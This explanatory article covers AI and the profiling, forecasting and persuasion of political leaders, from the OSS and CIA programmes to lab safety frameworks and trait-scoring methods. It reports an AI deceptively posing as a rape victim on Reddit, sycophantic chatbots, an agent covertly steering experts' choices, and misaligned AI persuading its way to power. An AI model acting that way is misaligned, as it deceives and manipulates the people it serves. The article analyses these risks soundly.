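# Predicting and steering individual political leaders with AI

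## What it means to predict or steer a leader

At-a-distance assessment is the practice of judging a person's psychology from speeches, interviews, biography and reports, without examining the person. Intelligence agencies use it on foreign presidents and prime ministers, and scholars use it on leaders living and dead. For most of its history, psychiatrists, regional specialists and trained readers of transcripts did the work. In the last few years, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have taken over parts of it. These models can also argue with people one to one, which raises the question of whether AI could influence what a particular leader does as well as predict it.

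### Four claims

Someone who says that an AI system "understands" a president could mean any of four things:

1. It describes the president's personality accurately.
2. It predicts what the president will do. A prediction here is a statement about a named leader's future action, made beforehand and specific enough to score.
3. It can change the president's mind, so that he or she takes a decision he or she would not otherwise have taken. This is steering.
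4. It can change what the state does, which also depends on parliaments, ministries, armies and courts.

Evidence for one of these is often presented as evidence for the next, which it usually isn't. Woodrow Wilson's handling of the League of Nations in 1919 is an example. The psychologist David Winter retells it in Post's *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003), drawing on a classic study by Alexander and Juliette George. Biographers largely agree that Wilson announced visionary goals, refused to compromise when opposed, and turned against close supporters. But the Georges thought that the same drives often brought him success, especially during his rise, and hardened into self-defeating stubbornness once an issue had become emotionally charged. An observer who described Wilson correctly but misjudged how he felt about the treaty could have forecast a deal with the Senate.

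Suppose the observer got that right too, and predicted that Wilson would refuse every alteration. The forecast would have been correct and of no use to anyone trying to move him. His aide Edward House had already lost his friendship by advising compromise, and Edward Grey, the former British foreign secretary, and Wilson's own wife urged him in vain. As for the fourth claim, nobody needed to persuade Wilson of the merits of the League. He campaigned for it across the country until a stroke ended his political career, and the United States still stayed out. (A Wilson whom somebody had talked into compromise might well have got the treaty through, which is why the third claim is worth worrying about at all.)

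It is also possible to predict or influence a leader without a profile of their character. A person who knows nothing of a senator's character can predict most of the senator's votes from the party label. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI systems that leaders or their staff choose to consult may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. This may change a leader's decision even though nobody has studied the leader or wants a particular outcome.

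### How the practice grew

The American government's study of foreign leaders began with Adolf Hitler. In December 1942 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, received an unsigned 68-page study of him, which stayed secret until 2000. The study, which Post summarises, is an odd document that covers Hitler's insomnia, his moustache, his love of Wagner and trapeze artists, and the way he entered a hall. It also contains some real insight into his messianic idea of himself. Post complains that an official could finish it feeling better acquainted with Hitler but have no idea what to do next.

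A few months later William Donovan, the head of the OSS, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for more. Donovan wanted to know what drove Hitler, and he also wanted a prediction of what Hitler "might do if things begin to go against him". Langer and his helpers interviewed everyone they could find who had met Hitler and gathered over 11,000 pages of material, according to the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*. Their 249-page report ended with a section on Hitler's probable behaviour, including a forecast of suicide. Langer never found out how much the people running the war relied on it.

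In 1960 the CIA assembled about twenty psychiatrists, psychologists and physicians to study films, speeches and interviews of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. One of them, Bryant Wedge, sent President Kennedy a memorandum before the Vienna summit of 1961. The panel thought that Khrushchev could tolerate disagreement but that there was no point in trying to convince him. *In Memoriam* (Tsao, 2021), a CIA obituary of two of the agency's profilers, credits one of them, Laurence Cove, with a similar forecast in a later case. He correctly predicted that the opposing leader's personality and motives would probably make negotiations futile.

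Jerrold Post, the other subject of that obituary, was a psychiatrist who joined the CIA in 1965 to run a pilot programme and stayed for twenty-one years. The programme became the Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior, where psychiatrists and psychologists worked with anthropologists, historians and political scientists. They read authorised and hostile biographies and questioned diplomats who had dealt with the leader in person. The diplomats were often the richer source, because embassies had reported on weapons purchases and economic plans but seldom on what the leader was like.

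Its best-known products are the profiles of Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt that President Carter studied before the Camp David summit of 1978. *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979) describes how Post's team made them. Officials who knew Sadat kept mentioning his concern with his place in history and his dislike of detail. They also said that Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, had often got past deadlocks over technical points by appealing to Sadat's long-range goals. This is an early example of tailoring, which means fitting a message to what one knows about its recipient. Begin had spent part of his Soviet imprisonment correcting his jailers on Soviet law. A third paper warned Carter what would happen when a leader who thought in broad terms had to bargain with one who focused on legal detail. Carter acted as middleman and kept direct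 contact between the two to a minimum.

"After spending 13 days with the two principals," Carter said, "I wouldn't change a word." Carter was well placed to judge, and his remark is good evidence that he found the profiles accurate and useful. It is much weaker evidence that they could predict what the leaders would do, and it doesn't show how much they contributed to the agreement. Post himself held that most decisions by leaders have several causes, and that personality matters most in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures. Some colleagues doubted even this. In Brookings' *Jerrold Post*, a former colleague recalls the objection that Post had never put Saddam Hussein on a couch.

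University researchers, meanwhile, wanted scores that they could compare across leaders. Margaret Hermann developed what is now called leadership trait analysis, which scores seven traits from a leader's spontaneous speech. Others studied the operational code, a leader's beliefs about politics and how best to act in it. Nathan Leites introduced the idea in a 1951 study of Soviet thinking, and Stephen Walker and his colleagues later found ways to quantify it. The two traditions were always in contact. Hermann and Winter sat on the advisory panel of Post's unit. When a coup brought a stranger to power and the only material was a speech or one press conference, the unit used their kind of scoring for a first approximation. *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance* (Schafer, 2000) describes several difficulties with the raw material: public words may differ from private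 ones, prepared words from spontaneous ones, and the leader's words from the advisers'.

Both traditions now use language models. The CIA has built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign leaders, as The New York Times reported in *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Scholars use the models in two quite different ways, and the difference affects how to interpret a result. Some give the model a politician's words to score. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes how Birkenmaier and Lechner had the model DeepSeek-V3 look for signs of agency and communion (roughly, self-assertion and warmth towards others) in 15,000 sentences from German politics. Others ask the model about a politician without giving it any of the politician's words. O'Hagan and Schein had a GPT model place US senators on an ideological scale, and its placements correlated highly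 with NOMINATE, a standard scale that political scientists compute from recorded votes. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025), which reports that finding, points out that such answers are closer to a measure of how people perceive a politician than to a measure of behaviour. For a famous leader, they may contain a great deal of information, but it reflects the leader's existing reputation.

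Despite all this activity, there is no long record of how often the profiles were right. Dekleva, a psychiatrist who profiles leaders himself, concedes in *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (2018) that some of Post's predictions were wrong and that nobody has rigorously tested this type of work against outcomes.

### How a prediction is scored

A test of that kind needs forecasts that leave no room for argument afterwards, which profiles tend not to provide. Winter and his colleagues once described George H. W. Bush as a peacemaker, "not prone to seek political ends through violence and war", but noted that he could react with anger to a threat from someone he saw as unlike himself. After Bush fought the Gulf War, they judged his conduct of it consistent with the overall profile. An analyst who can reconcile a profile equally well with peace and with war has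 not predicted either. The team also said that a profile can only support "if/then" statements, because nobody can foresee the situations a leader will meet. That is fair, but an if/then statement can still be a prediction if it is specific enough. Anyone could have scored "If Iraq invades Kuwait, Bush will order an attack on Iraqi forces within six months, probability 70 percent" once Iraq had invaded.

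Scoring starts from the base rate, which is how often an event happens in comparable cases, before considering anything specific to the individual. If 20 of 50 prime ministers in a similar position called an early election, the base rate is 40 percent. To show that it adds anything, a method must beat a baseline, which is a simple rule such as giving the base rate as the forecast every time, assuming a legislator votes with the party, or assuming a leader does what he did last time. Even a method that correctly predicts 95 percent of a legislator's votes adds nothing if the party label alone predicts 96 percent.

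Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance will happen. Calibration is useful but not enough, because a forecaster who only repeats an accurate base rate is well calibrated but tells her client nothing about the particular leader.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a single number on a set of probability forecasts. For each forecast, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares:

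Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. Answering "50 percent" to everything always earns 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts about an invented prime minister, alongside what the base rates alone would have given:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Base rate | Squared error of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an election before July | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
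| Dismisses the finance minister before the budget | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Signs the border treaty at the summit | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.31 | | 0.24 |

The forecaster favored the correct outcome in two of the three events but still scored worse than the base rates, and worse than a forecast of 50 percent for every event. Nearly all of her error came from the treaty, where she was almost certain and wrong. If she had said 60 percent there, her score would have been 0.16, better than both. Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone by, because a single surprise decides the result.

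Forecasts of the decisions people most want to foresee, such as wars and resignations, are also hard to evaluate because these events are rare. Suppose a leader starts a war in one crisis out of fifty. A forecaster who always answers "2 percent" earns a Brier score of 0.0196, and one who always answers "never" earns 0.02. Both scores look excellent and are almost identical, but neither forecaster can tell which crisis will lead to war. To show that a profile helps predict such events, a researcher needs many of them, and no single leader's record contains enough.

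Personality scores need to be tested for reliability and validity before anyone bases a forecast on them. A measure is reliable if repeated measurement gives the same score. Two trained coders who read the same interview should give it nearly the same score, and Winter gives a correlation of about 0.85 as typical of well-designed measures. A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure and predicts behaviour. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a speechwriter wrote the text, the coders may agree on a score that describes the speechwriter rather than the leader.

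Steering is harder to test than prediction because it requires knowing what the leader would have done otherwise. A researcher can show a message to a random half of ten thousand voters and compare the two halves, but a single leader offers no such comparison. Sadat made concessions after Kissinger appealed to his sense of history, but he might have made them anyway. The nearest substitute is to have forecasters record, before each attempt at persuasion, how likely the decision is without it. Researchers can then check, over many attempts and many leaders, whether the decisions happen more often than those forecasts implied. This test relies on the forecasts being accurate, so doubts about prediction also apply to any claim that somebody has steered a leader.

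## Three views of the danger

People who have thought about AI and political leaders disagree mainly about who would do the influencing. Some expect a hostile state, a company or an AI system with its own aims to study a leader and talk him into a decision (the steering view). Sceptics answer that leaders are hard to predict and harder to influence, however persuasive the speaker (the sceptical view). Others worry about AI advisers, meaning AI systems that leaders or their staff choose to consult (the adviser view).

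Most of the writing on every side is about voters or chatbot users, and very little is about heads of government. Applying any of the views to one leader therefore requires extra premises, which are often the weakest part of the argument.

### The steering view

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might have some very strange results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites this alongside an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expects super-persuasive AI to win over a great many people at once, possibly including himself. Neither man argued for his prediction or mentioned presidents.

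Linch writes for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very capable AI. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) uses "persuasion" for almost any skilled way of getting people to think or do what the persuader wants. This includes lying, telling only those true facts that point one way, and changing what someone believes about other people. For example, a general who wrongly thinks that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and if enough generals make the same mistake, their belief becomes true. Linch excludes crude threats and crude bribes.

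"Superhuman" has a fairly modest meaning here. Linch ranks persuaders in tiers, from the median person through the median professional to the best humans on record. In diplomacy, the top tier includes Henry Kissinger, who appealed to Sadat's long-range goals, as Post's team noted. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than such people in several respects, but it would not need a form of words that takes over the listener's mind the way an exploit takes over a computer.

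The argument continues that AI already persuades within the human range, could go well past the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. That ability would help in many of the earliest and most likely ways AI systems might take power. It could also do catastrophic damage without a takeover, for instance by leaving people with false beliefs just when they have to decide what to do about AI.

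Experiments support the step about present ability. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, sees much less of this outside the laboratory and places present systems, on a broad definition of persuasion, somewhere between the median person and the median professional. One reason Linch gives in the later essay is that persuasion-heavy industries have adopted language models at about the ordinary white-collar rate, while software engineers, whose work the models actually do well, adopted them much faster.

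There is still reason to worry, partly because experiments may limit how persuasive the models can be. An ethics board will not usually let a chatbot lie to volunteers about who it is, but somebody trying to manipulate a president would not need a board's approval. Linch cites researchers from Zurich who covertly ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a Reddit debating forum, where it posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Its success in changing minds put it at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, contractors' ratings of the same model's written arguments put it at about the 78th. The first figure is based on minds changed and the second on raters' opinions, so the gap between them does not show how much lying adds.

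Linch's view has also moved slightly away from Altman's. After METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, Linch came to think superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If the automation comes first, superhuman persuasion will arrive at about the same time as many other abilities, and it may not be the most worrying of them.

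Suppose that the forecast comes true anyway. A persuasive AI still has to get from a conversation to an act of state, and for that it needs five things:

1. Access to the leader. Something the AI composes must reach the leader, either directly or through a person the leader listens to.
2. A model of the leader. The AI must know enough about what this person wants, fears and believes to choose an approach.
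3. An effective message. The approach must change the decision, and not just the leader's mood or the politeness of the reply.
4. A leader with authority to act. The decision must be one that the leader can take.
5. A state that carries the decision out. Ministries, armies and courts must go along with it, or at least fail to stop it.

The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of its links, each given that the earlier ones hold. If each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. If each has a 50 percent chance, the whole chain has about a 3 percent chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and these figures only illustrate how the whole chain can be unlikely even when each link is moderately likely.

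A defender of the steering view can reply that someone can try many times. Fifty independent attempts at 3 percent each give roughly an 80 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But attempts on the same leader are unlikely to be independent, because an office that screens out one approach will probably screen out the next, and a leader who has caught one attempt will be warier of the rest. Attempts on fifty different leaders come closer to independence, which suggests that the danger is greater from someone willing to steer any of several leaders than from someone who needs a particular one.

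Such a person can also choose a state where the links are strong. In a personalist regime, meaning a government in which one person decides with few checks from party, army or law, authority and execution are nearly assured. AI might strengthen execution in other states too. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. An order that once needed thousands of officials to cooperate would then need fewer, so fewer people could refuse it.

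Not every attempt needs all five links, either. If a message works on nearly anyone, the attempt doesn't need a model of the leader. An AI could therefore become very good at steering leaders even if profiling them remains as doubtful as ever.

As for the message, Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, thinks that most persuasion works by showing people that something is in their interest, and that the easiest way to do this is to find something that really is. He thinks most people wrongly imagine a dark art, in which a charismatic person finds exactly the words that produce the right emotion. He compares the persuader to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the difference in price, while the people on the other side of each trade also gain. In the same way, an AI could search for actions that benefit both the target and itself (or whoever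 deployed it), and then present true evidence for them. Binder thinks this is a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and that the bound is probably well above human level.

This argument is stronger for leaders than it may look, because checking facts is not enough to protect them. A president's staff can reject a claim if it's false, but they have no such reason to reject a proposal that is accurately described and good for the president. A foreign government's AI might search through thousands of possible trade terms, loans and joint announcements for one that would help the president win re-election and also give the foreign government a port. Such a deal could benefit the president but harm the people he governs. It is also not obvious that this is manipulation. Diplomats have always looked for such bargains, and it would be hard to object in principle to an AI that only made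 them better at it.

### The sceptical view

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can already use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible somewhere, and he cannot find them. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed with the chatbot for an hour or more.

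The polling comparison is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and AI does best in experiments through conversation, not advertisements. The canvassing result is more relevant, because it involved the kind of conversation that works so well in the laboratory. But it measures only attention, so it doesn't show whether the two or three who kept talking changed their minds.

Tadepalli's other main example is OpenAI's series of reports, published since 2024, on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The reports are good evidence that cheap mass propaganda has failed. But they are poor evidence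 about operations aimed at an individual, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and an attempt to influence one defence minister would score very low on a scale of public reach.

Tadepalli attributes the gap between laboratory and real-world results to experiments being "easy-mode persuasion". There, the AI has advantages that a doorstep canvasser lacks: participants have volunteered their attention, their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold the belief in question very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

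Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, comes to much the same conclusion. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the models are persuasive but calls this the "easy" part, because getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon defines persuasion more narrowly than Linch does, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Part of their apparent disagreement therefore comes from their different definitions. The limits that experiments find on honest argument may be reassuring, but those experiments cover only some of what Linch fears.

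Simon also reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language model costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Low cost is a large part of why AI matters for mass persuasion, since the saving adds up for a campaign that needs a hundred thousand votes. It hardly matters to a state that wants to influence one prime minister, because such a state would be willing to spend millions.

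Some of the sceptics' other arguments about voters should apply with more force to leaders. A head of government has a guarded diary, officials who filter incoming information, advisers who will argue against a bad idea, and a record of public commitments that makes it embarrassing to change course. People who reach high office also tend to have firm political views, which Simon thinks are the hardest to shift. Wilson's closest friend and his wife both had ready access to him and still could not change his mind.

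Attention, however, is less scarce than it looks. A voter can delete a chatbot's text message, but a president at a summit has to listen to the other side for hours, and an AI could have prepared every line. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum post, argues that evolution should have made people hard to talk into important actions through brief contact with parties they don't trust, because anyone so easily persuaded would have fared badly. It also suggests that friends and partners probably have far more influence because they spend much more personal time with a person, and that AI could supply that kind of time. The sceptical view is therefore strong when applied to a clever message from a stranger, but considerably weaker when applied to a long acquaintance.

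Sceptics need a separate argument about predicting leaders, because the failure of election advertisements doesn't show whether anybody can foresee a prime minister's next decision. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how leaders misjudge one another, asked the relevant question in the title of a 2013 article, *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* A leader's character matters to an outcome only if another person in the same office, facing the same situation, would have acted differently, and nobody can observe what that other person would have done. Historians can compare a president with his predecessor or with the opponent he beat, but the situations differ too, and allies, parties, budgets and enemies may leave anyone in the office with much the same choice.

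If Jervis's doubt is right, a profile of the leader would add little to a forecast, and changing the leader's mind would do little to change what the state does. Both points weaken the steering view, but neither implies that leaders are hard to predict. When the situation dictates a leader's decision, the decision is fairly easy to predict from the situation alone, just as a party label predicts a senator's votes. "Leaders are unpredictable" and "leaders hardly matter" are therefore different sceptical claims, and to some extent they conflict. The people who find a leader hardest to forecast usually think that his personal choices matter a lot.

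### What developers and regulators watch for

AI companies have had to take a side in this argument because their safety frameworks list the abilities they will measure and prepare for. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, issued in 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. At the top of the persuasion scale, it put a model that could convince almost anyone, presumably including heads of government, to act against their own natural interest.

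In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. Its recent models had reached the "medium" level by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems with persuasion need a response from society as a whole.

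This position is reasonable for mass persuasion, because opinion among millions of people usually moves slowly and opponents can answer back. The criteria give a different result when the target is one leader. An order to attack can be instantaneous and irremediable, and its harm can be as severe as anything on OpenAI's list. The main obstacle is measurability, since laboratories cannot recruit a sample of presidents to study. How new the risk is can also be questioned, since leaders have always had flatterers and foreign envoys around them.

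The change also matters in practice, because under the 2025 framework a model that reaches "High" in a tracked category must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A ban on political campaigning applies regardless of how persuasive a model is, and does not require OpenAI to measure its persuasiveness. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal the one big change he was definitely not okay with, and noted that the other leading laboratories' frameworks had also left out persuasion.

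OpenAI may yet reverse the decision. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on the way. The reasons concerned hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, OpenAI cited the security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework, which leaves out persuasion, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

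Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. The definition covers models so manipulative that somebody could misuse them to systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in "identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as the likely result. A conversation with a minister during a crisis would seem to qualify if DeepMind identified it as such a context.

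The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the danger more directly. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, and the definition includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. It also mentions personalised targeting and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess this risk in Europe, although its own framework no longer tracks it.

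These definitions fit the steering view well, because they describe either someone misusing a model or the deliberate distortion of what people believe. They fit less well when a leader asks a chatbot for advice and likes the answer, and nobody intended the result.

### The adviser view

Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, worries about AI repeating leaders' own assumptions back to them. An ordinary chatbot that agrees a little too readily would do this, if the leader trusts it.

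Chatbots agree too readily with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and to repair it. According to Stanford University's account (2026), they also became more certain that they were in the right. Participants rated the flattering answers as more trustworthy and were more likely to come back for more. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users know the models flatter them but do not realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more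 morally dogmatic".

These were members of the public discussing quarrels, which is very different from a cabinet discussing policy. Yet a head of government seems, if anything, more exposed. Many of the people around a president already have reasons to agree with him, and a president who has won repeatedly by trusting his own judgement has reasons to keep trusting it. An AI adviser that also agrees with him removes one of the few remaining chances that somebody will object.

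An AI adviser can also have biases of its own, which is a different problem from flattery. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports benchmark tests in which language models were biased in important areas of foreign policy, though it says careful instruction and further training could reduce this. A sycophantic model would push hawkish and dovish presidents in opposite directions, while a model with a fixed bias would push both the same way, along with any other government whose officials used it.

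The best evidence that professionals absorb such biases comes from a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what a policy causes, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent. Each specialist had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend whether to continue a policy. Each choice had two defensible options, and without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for its side, and the specialists went along with it on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

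The agent had much less success when it argued for a final recommendation directly, and that effect was not statistically significant. But the analytical choices themselves did much to determine the recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. When asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77 percent of participants repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

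Both options were always defensible, so the specialists lost little by going along with the agent. The trial does not show that they would have followed it into an obvious mistake. But many decisions that reach a president are also between defensible options, because his subordinates have already settled the ones with a clear answer. The trial also shows how an AI could influence a leader who never uses a computer. An analyst preparing a briefing chooses, with an AI agent's help, which comparison to draw and which estimate to trust. By the time the briefing reaches the president, the agent's preferences look like the analyst's own judgement.

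*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that it will be entirely in people's interest to trust what a capable AI system tells them, and that the difficulty will be noticing the occasional piece of bad advice. Together with the points above, this suggests that the usual picture of persuasion, a salesman trying to talk someone into something, is misleading. People may also put up less resistance to a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) reports that participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who believed they were talking to a human, and were more persuaded as a result.

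An AI adviser already has several of the five links in the steering view. It has access, because the leader invited it in. Months of private questions may have given it a better model of the leader than anyone has ever had. It also has the leader's attention and trust, which sceptics rightly say a stranger's chatbot lacks. Anyone who gained control of the adviser, whether by hacking it or by building it, would therefore start with the hardest part done, as would an AI system that had developed aims of its own. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects an AI model to be built around the Oval Office and thinks it could reshape decision-making, record-keeping and the constitutional limits on the president. The more of a government's work passes through one such model, the more anyone would gain by tampering with it.

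A serious opposing view is that AI advice could make leaders better at their jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that AI systems, used well, can challenge a leader's assumptions in a crisis, although they might also make groupthink worse. Human advisers risk their careers when they tell the president he is wrong. An aide can have a chatbot, which has no career to lose, make the strongest case against the president's plan every morning. AI should be compared with the advisers leaders have now, many of whom are also sycophants.

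Leaders probably wouldn't use it like that, given that Cheng's participants preferred the flattering version. Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) considers the same problem in armed forces and argues that design alone can never fully remove sycophancy, so militaries will also have to train the people who use these systems. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson puts more weight on the people around the leader. She argues that the more important someone's decisions are, the more that person needs to be immersed in a network that holds their power to account. She sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well. An official can check whether a source cited by a chatbot supports its answer, but has no reason to believe that the answer came from that source.

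One difficulty with the adviser view is that its central harm leaves little evidence. If a president already leans towards a war and the AI agrees, his decision looks exactly like the one he would have made alone. The AI has steered him only in the sense that he would have decided against the war if he had asked a franker adviser.

### Where the views part

Much of this dispute depends on facts that researchers can investigate, such as what a leader's public words reveal. An outside persuader has little else to go on, so it matters how a researcher or a language model turns a speech into a score for distrust or self-confidence, and how much the score depends on the choices made in doing so. It matters even more whether the score describes the leader, or the speechwriter and the occasion. If the scores are mostly noise, an outside persuader has a poor model of the leader, but an AI adviser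 that sees the leader's private questions loses nothing.

Forecasts are a tougher test of the same claim. If profilers understand leaders, their predictions about named individuals should beat base rates and simple rules, but sceptics expect that they won't. Language models raise the question again because they are trained on far more text about any given politician than a human profiler could read. They may have learned how that politician makes decisions, or only his party and reputation. Either way, their predictions would look very similar until he did something unexpected.

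Jervis's question of how much the leader decides matters to all three views. If institutions determine most of what states do, then neither a brilliant manipulator nor a flattering chatbot in the president's office can do much harm, and attention should shift to the few countries and kinds of decision where one person decides.

The disagreement about persuasion is over whether AI persuades better when it has information about the person, and whether officials respond to AI as the public does. If a message fitted to the individual works no better than a good general argument, even a perfect profile would be of little use for steering, and the long history of studying leaders from a distance would be less relevant to the danger than it seems. Sceptics would expect officials' experience, staff and firm opinions to protect them, whereas the adviser view implies that officials will defer much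 as the 50 specialists did, and afterwards describe the decision as their own.

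## How a profile is computed from a leader's words

Most methods for scoring a leader's transcripts follow similar steps. The researcher picks a feature of speech that should correlate with a trait or belief, counts it, divides by the number of times it could have occurred, and compares the result with the same figure for other leaders. Deciding what to count is harder than the arithmetic, and the choice of comparison group matters more than one might expect.

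*Introducing the American Women Political Leaders' Operational Codes Dataset* (Kesgin and McCormick, 2025) describes the assumption behind these profiles, that people's words reflect how they think about the world and how they think reflects what they do.

### Leadership trait analysis

Margaret Hermann's method scores seven traits. Coders used to do the scoring by hand, but software now does most of it. *Profiling Leaders at a Distance* (Mukaigawara and Kertzer, 2026) documents leadeR, an open-source package that follows the same scheme.

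| Trait | What raises the score | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Need for power | Verbs of controlling, influencing or impressing others | Verbs that could express power |
| Belief in ability to control events | Verbs in which the leader or the leader's group starts an action | Verbs with the leader or the group as subject |
| Conceptual complexity | Words that allow for shades and exceptions, such as "possibly" | Those words plus words of certainty, such as "absolutely" |
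| Self-confidence | "I", "me" or "my" where the leader starts something, speaks with authority or receives praise | All such pronouns |
| Task orientation | Words about getting work done, such as "plan" | Those words plus words about people and relationships, such as "appreciation" |
| Distrust | Mentions of outsiders that express doubt or suspicion | All mentions of outsiders |
| In-group bias | Mentions of the leader's own group that praise it or stress its strength or honour | All mentions of the group |

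One sentence can affect the scores for several traits. Suppose a president says, "I warned them that our great nation will certainly defend itself." The "I" counts towards self-confidence, "warned" towards need for power and "great" towards in-group bias, while "certainly" counts against conceptual complexity.

Each trait score is a simple share:

Trait score = occurrences that show the trait / all occurrences that could have shown it

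A prime minister who mentions outsiders 80 times, 28 of them with suspicion, scores 28/80 = 0.35 for distrust. Dividing by the number of opportunities to show a trait keeps leaders from scoring high on every trait just because they talk more.

Hermann prefers interviews and press conferences to set speeches, because leaders have less time to prepare their answers and less help with them. She asks for at least fifty answers of a hundred words or more. PsyCL's *FAQ*, which accompanies a public dataset of leaders' scores, calls any estimate from fewer than 4,000 words unreliable. The answers should also come from different dates, topics and audiences, so that the analyst can compute a general profile and check whether the scores change when, for example, the leader turns from the economy to a foreign rival. According to Hermann's chapter in Post's volume, these changes suggest which circumstances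 the leader responds to.

A distrust score of 0.35 means little until the analyst knows what other leaders score. Hermann collected scores for 122 political leaders to serve as a norm group, a stand-in for the typical leader. The usual comparison is

Standardised score = (leader's score − norm group's average) / norm group's standard deviation

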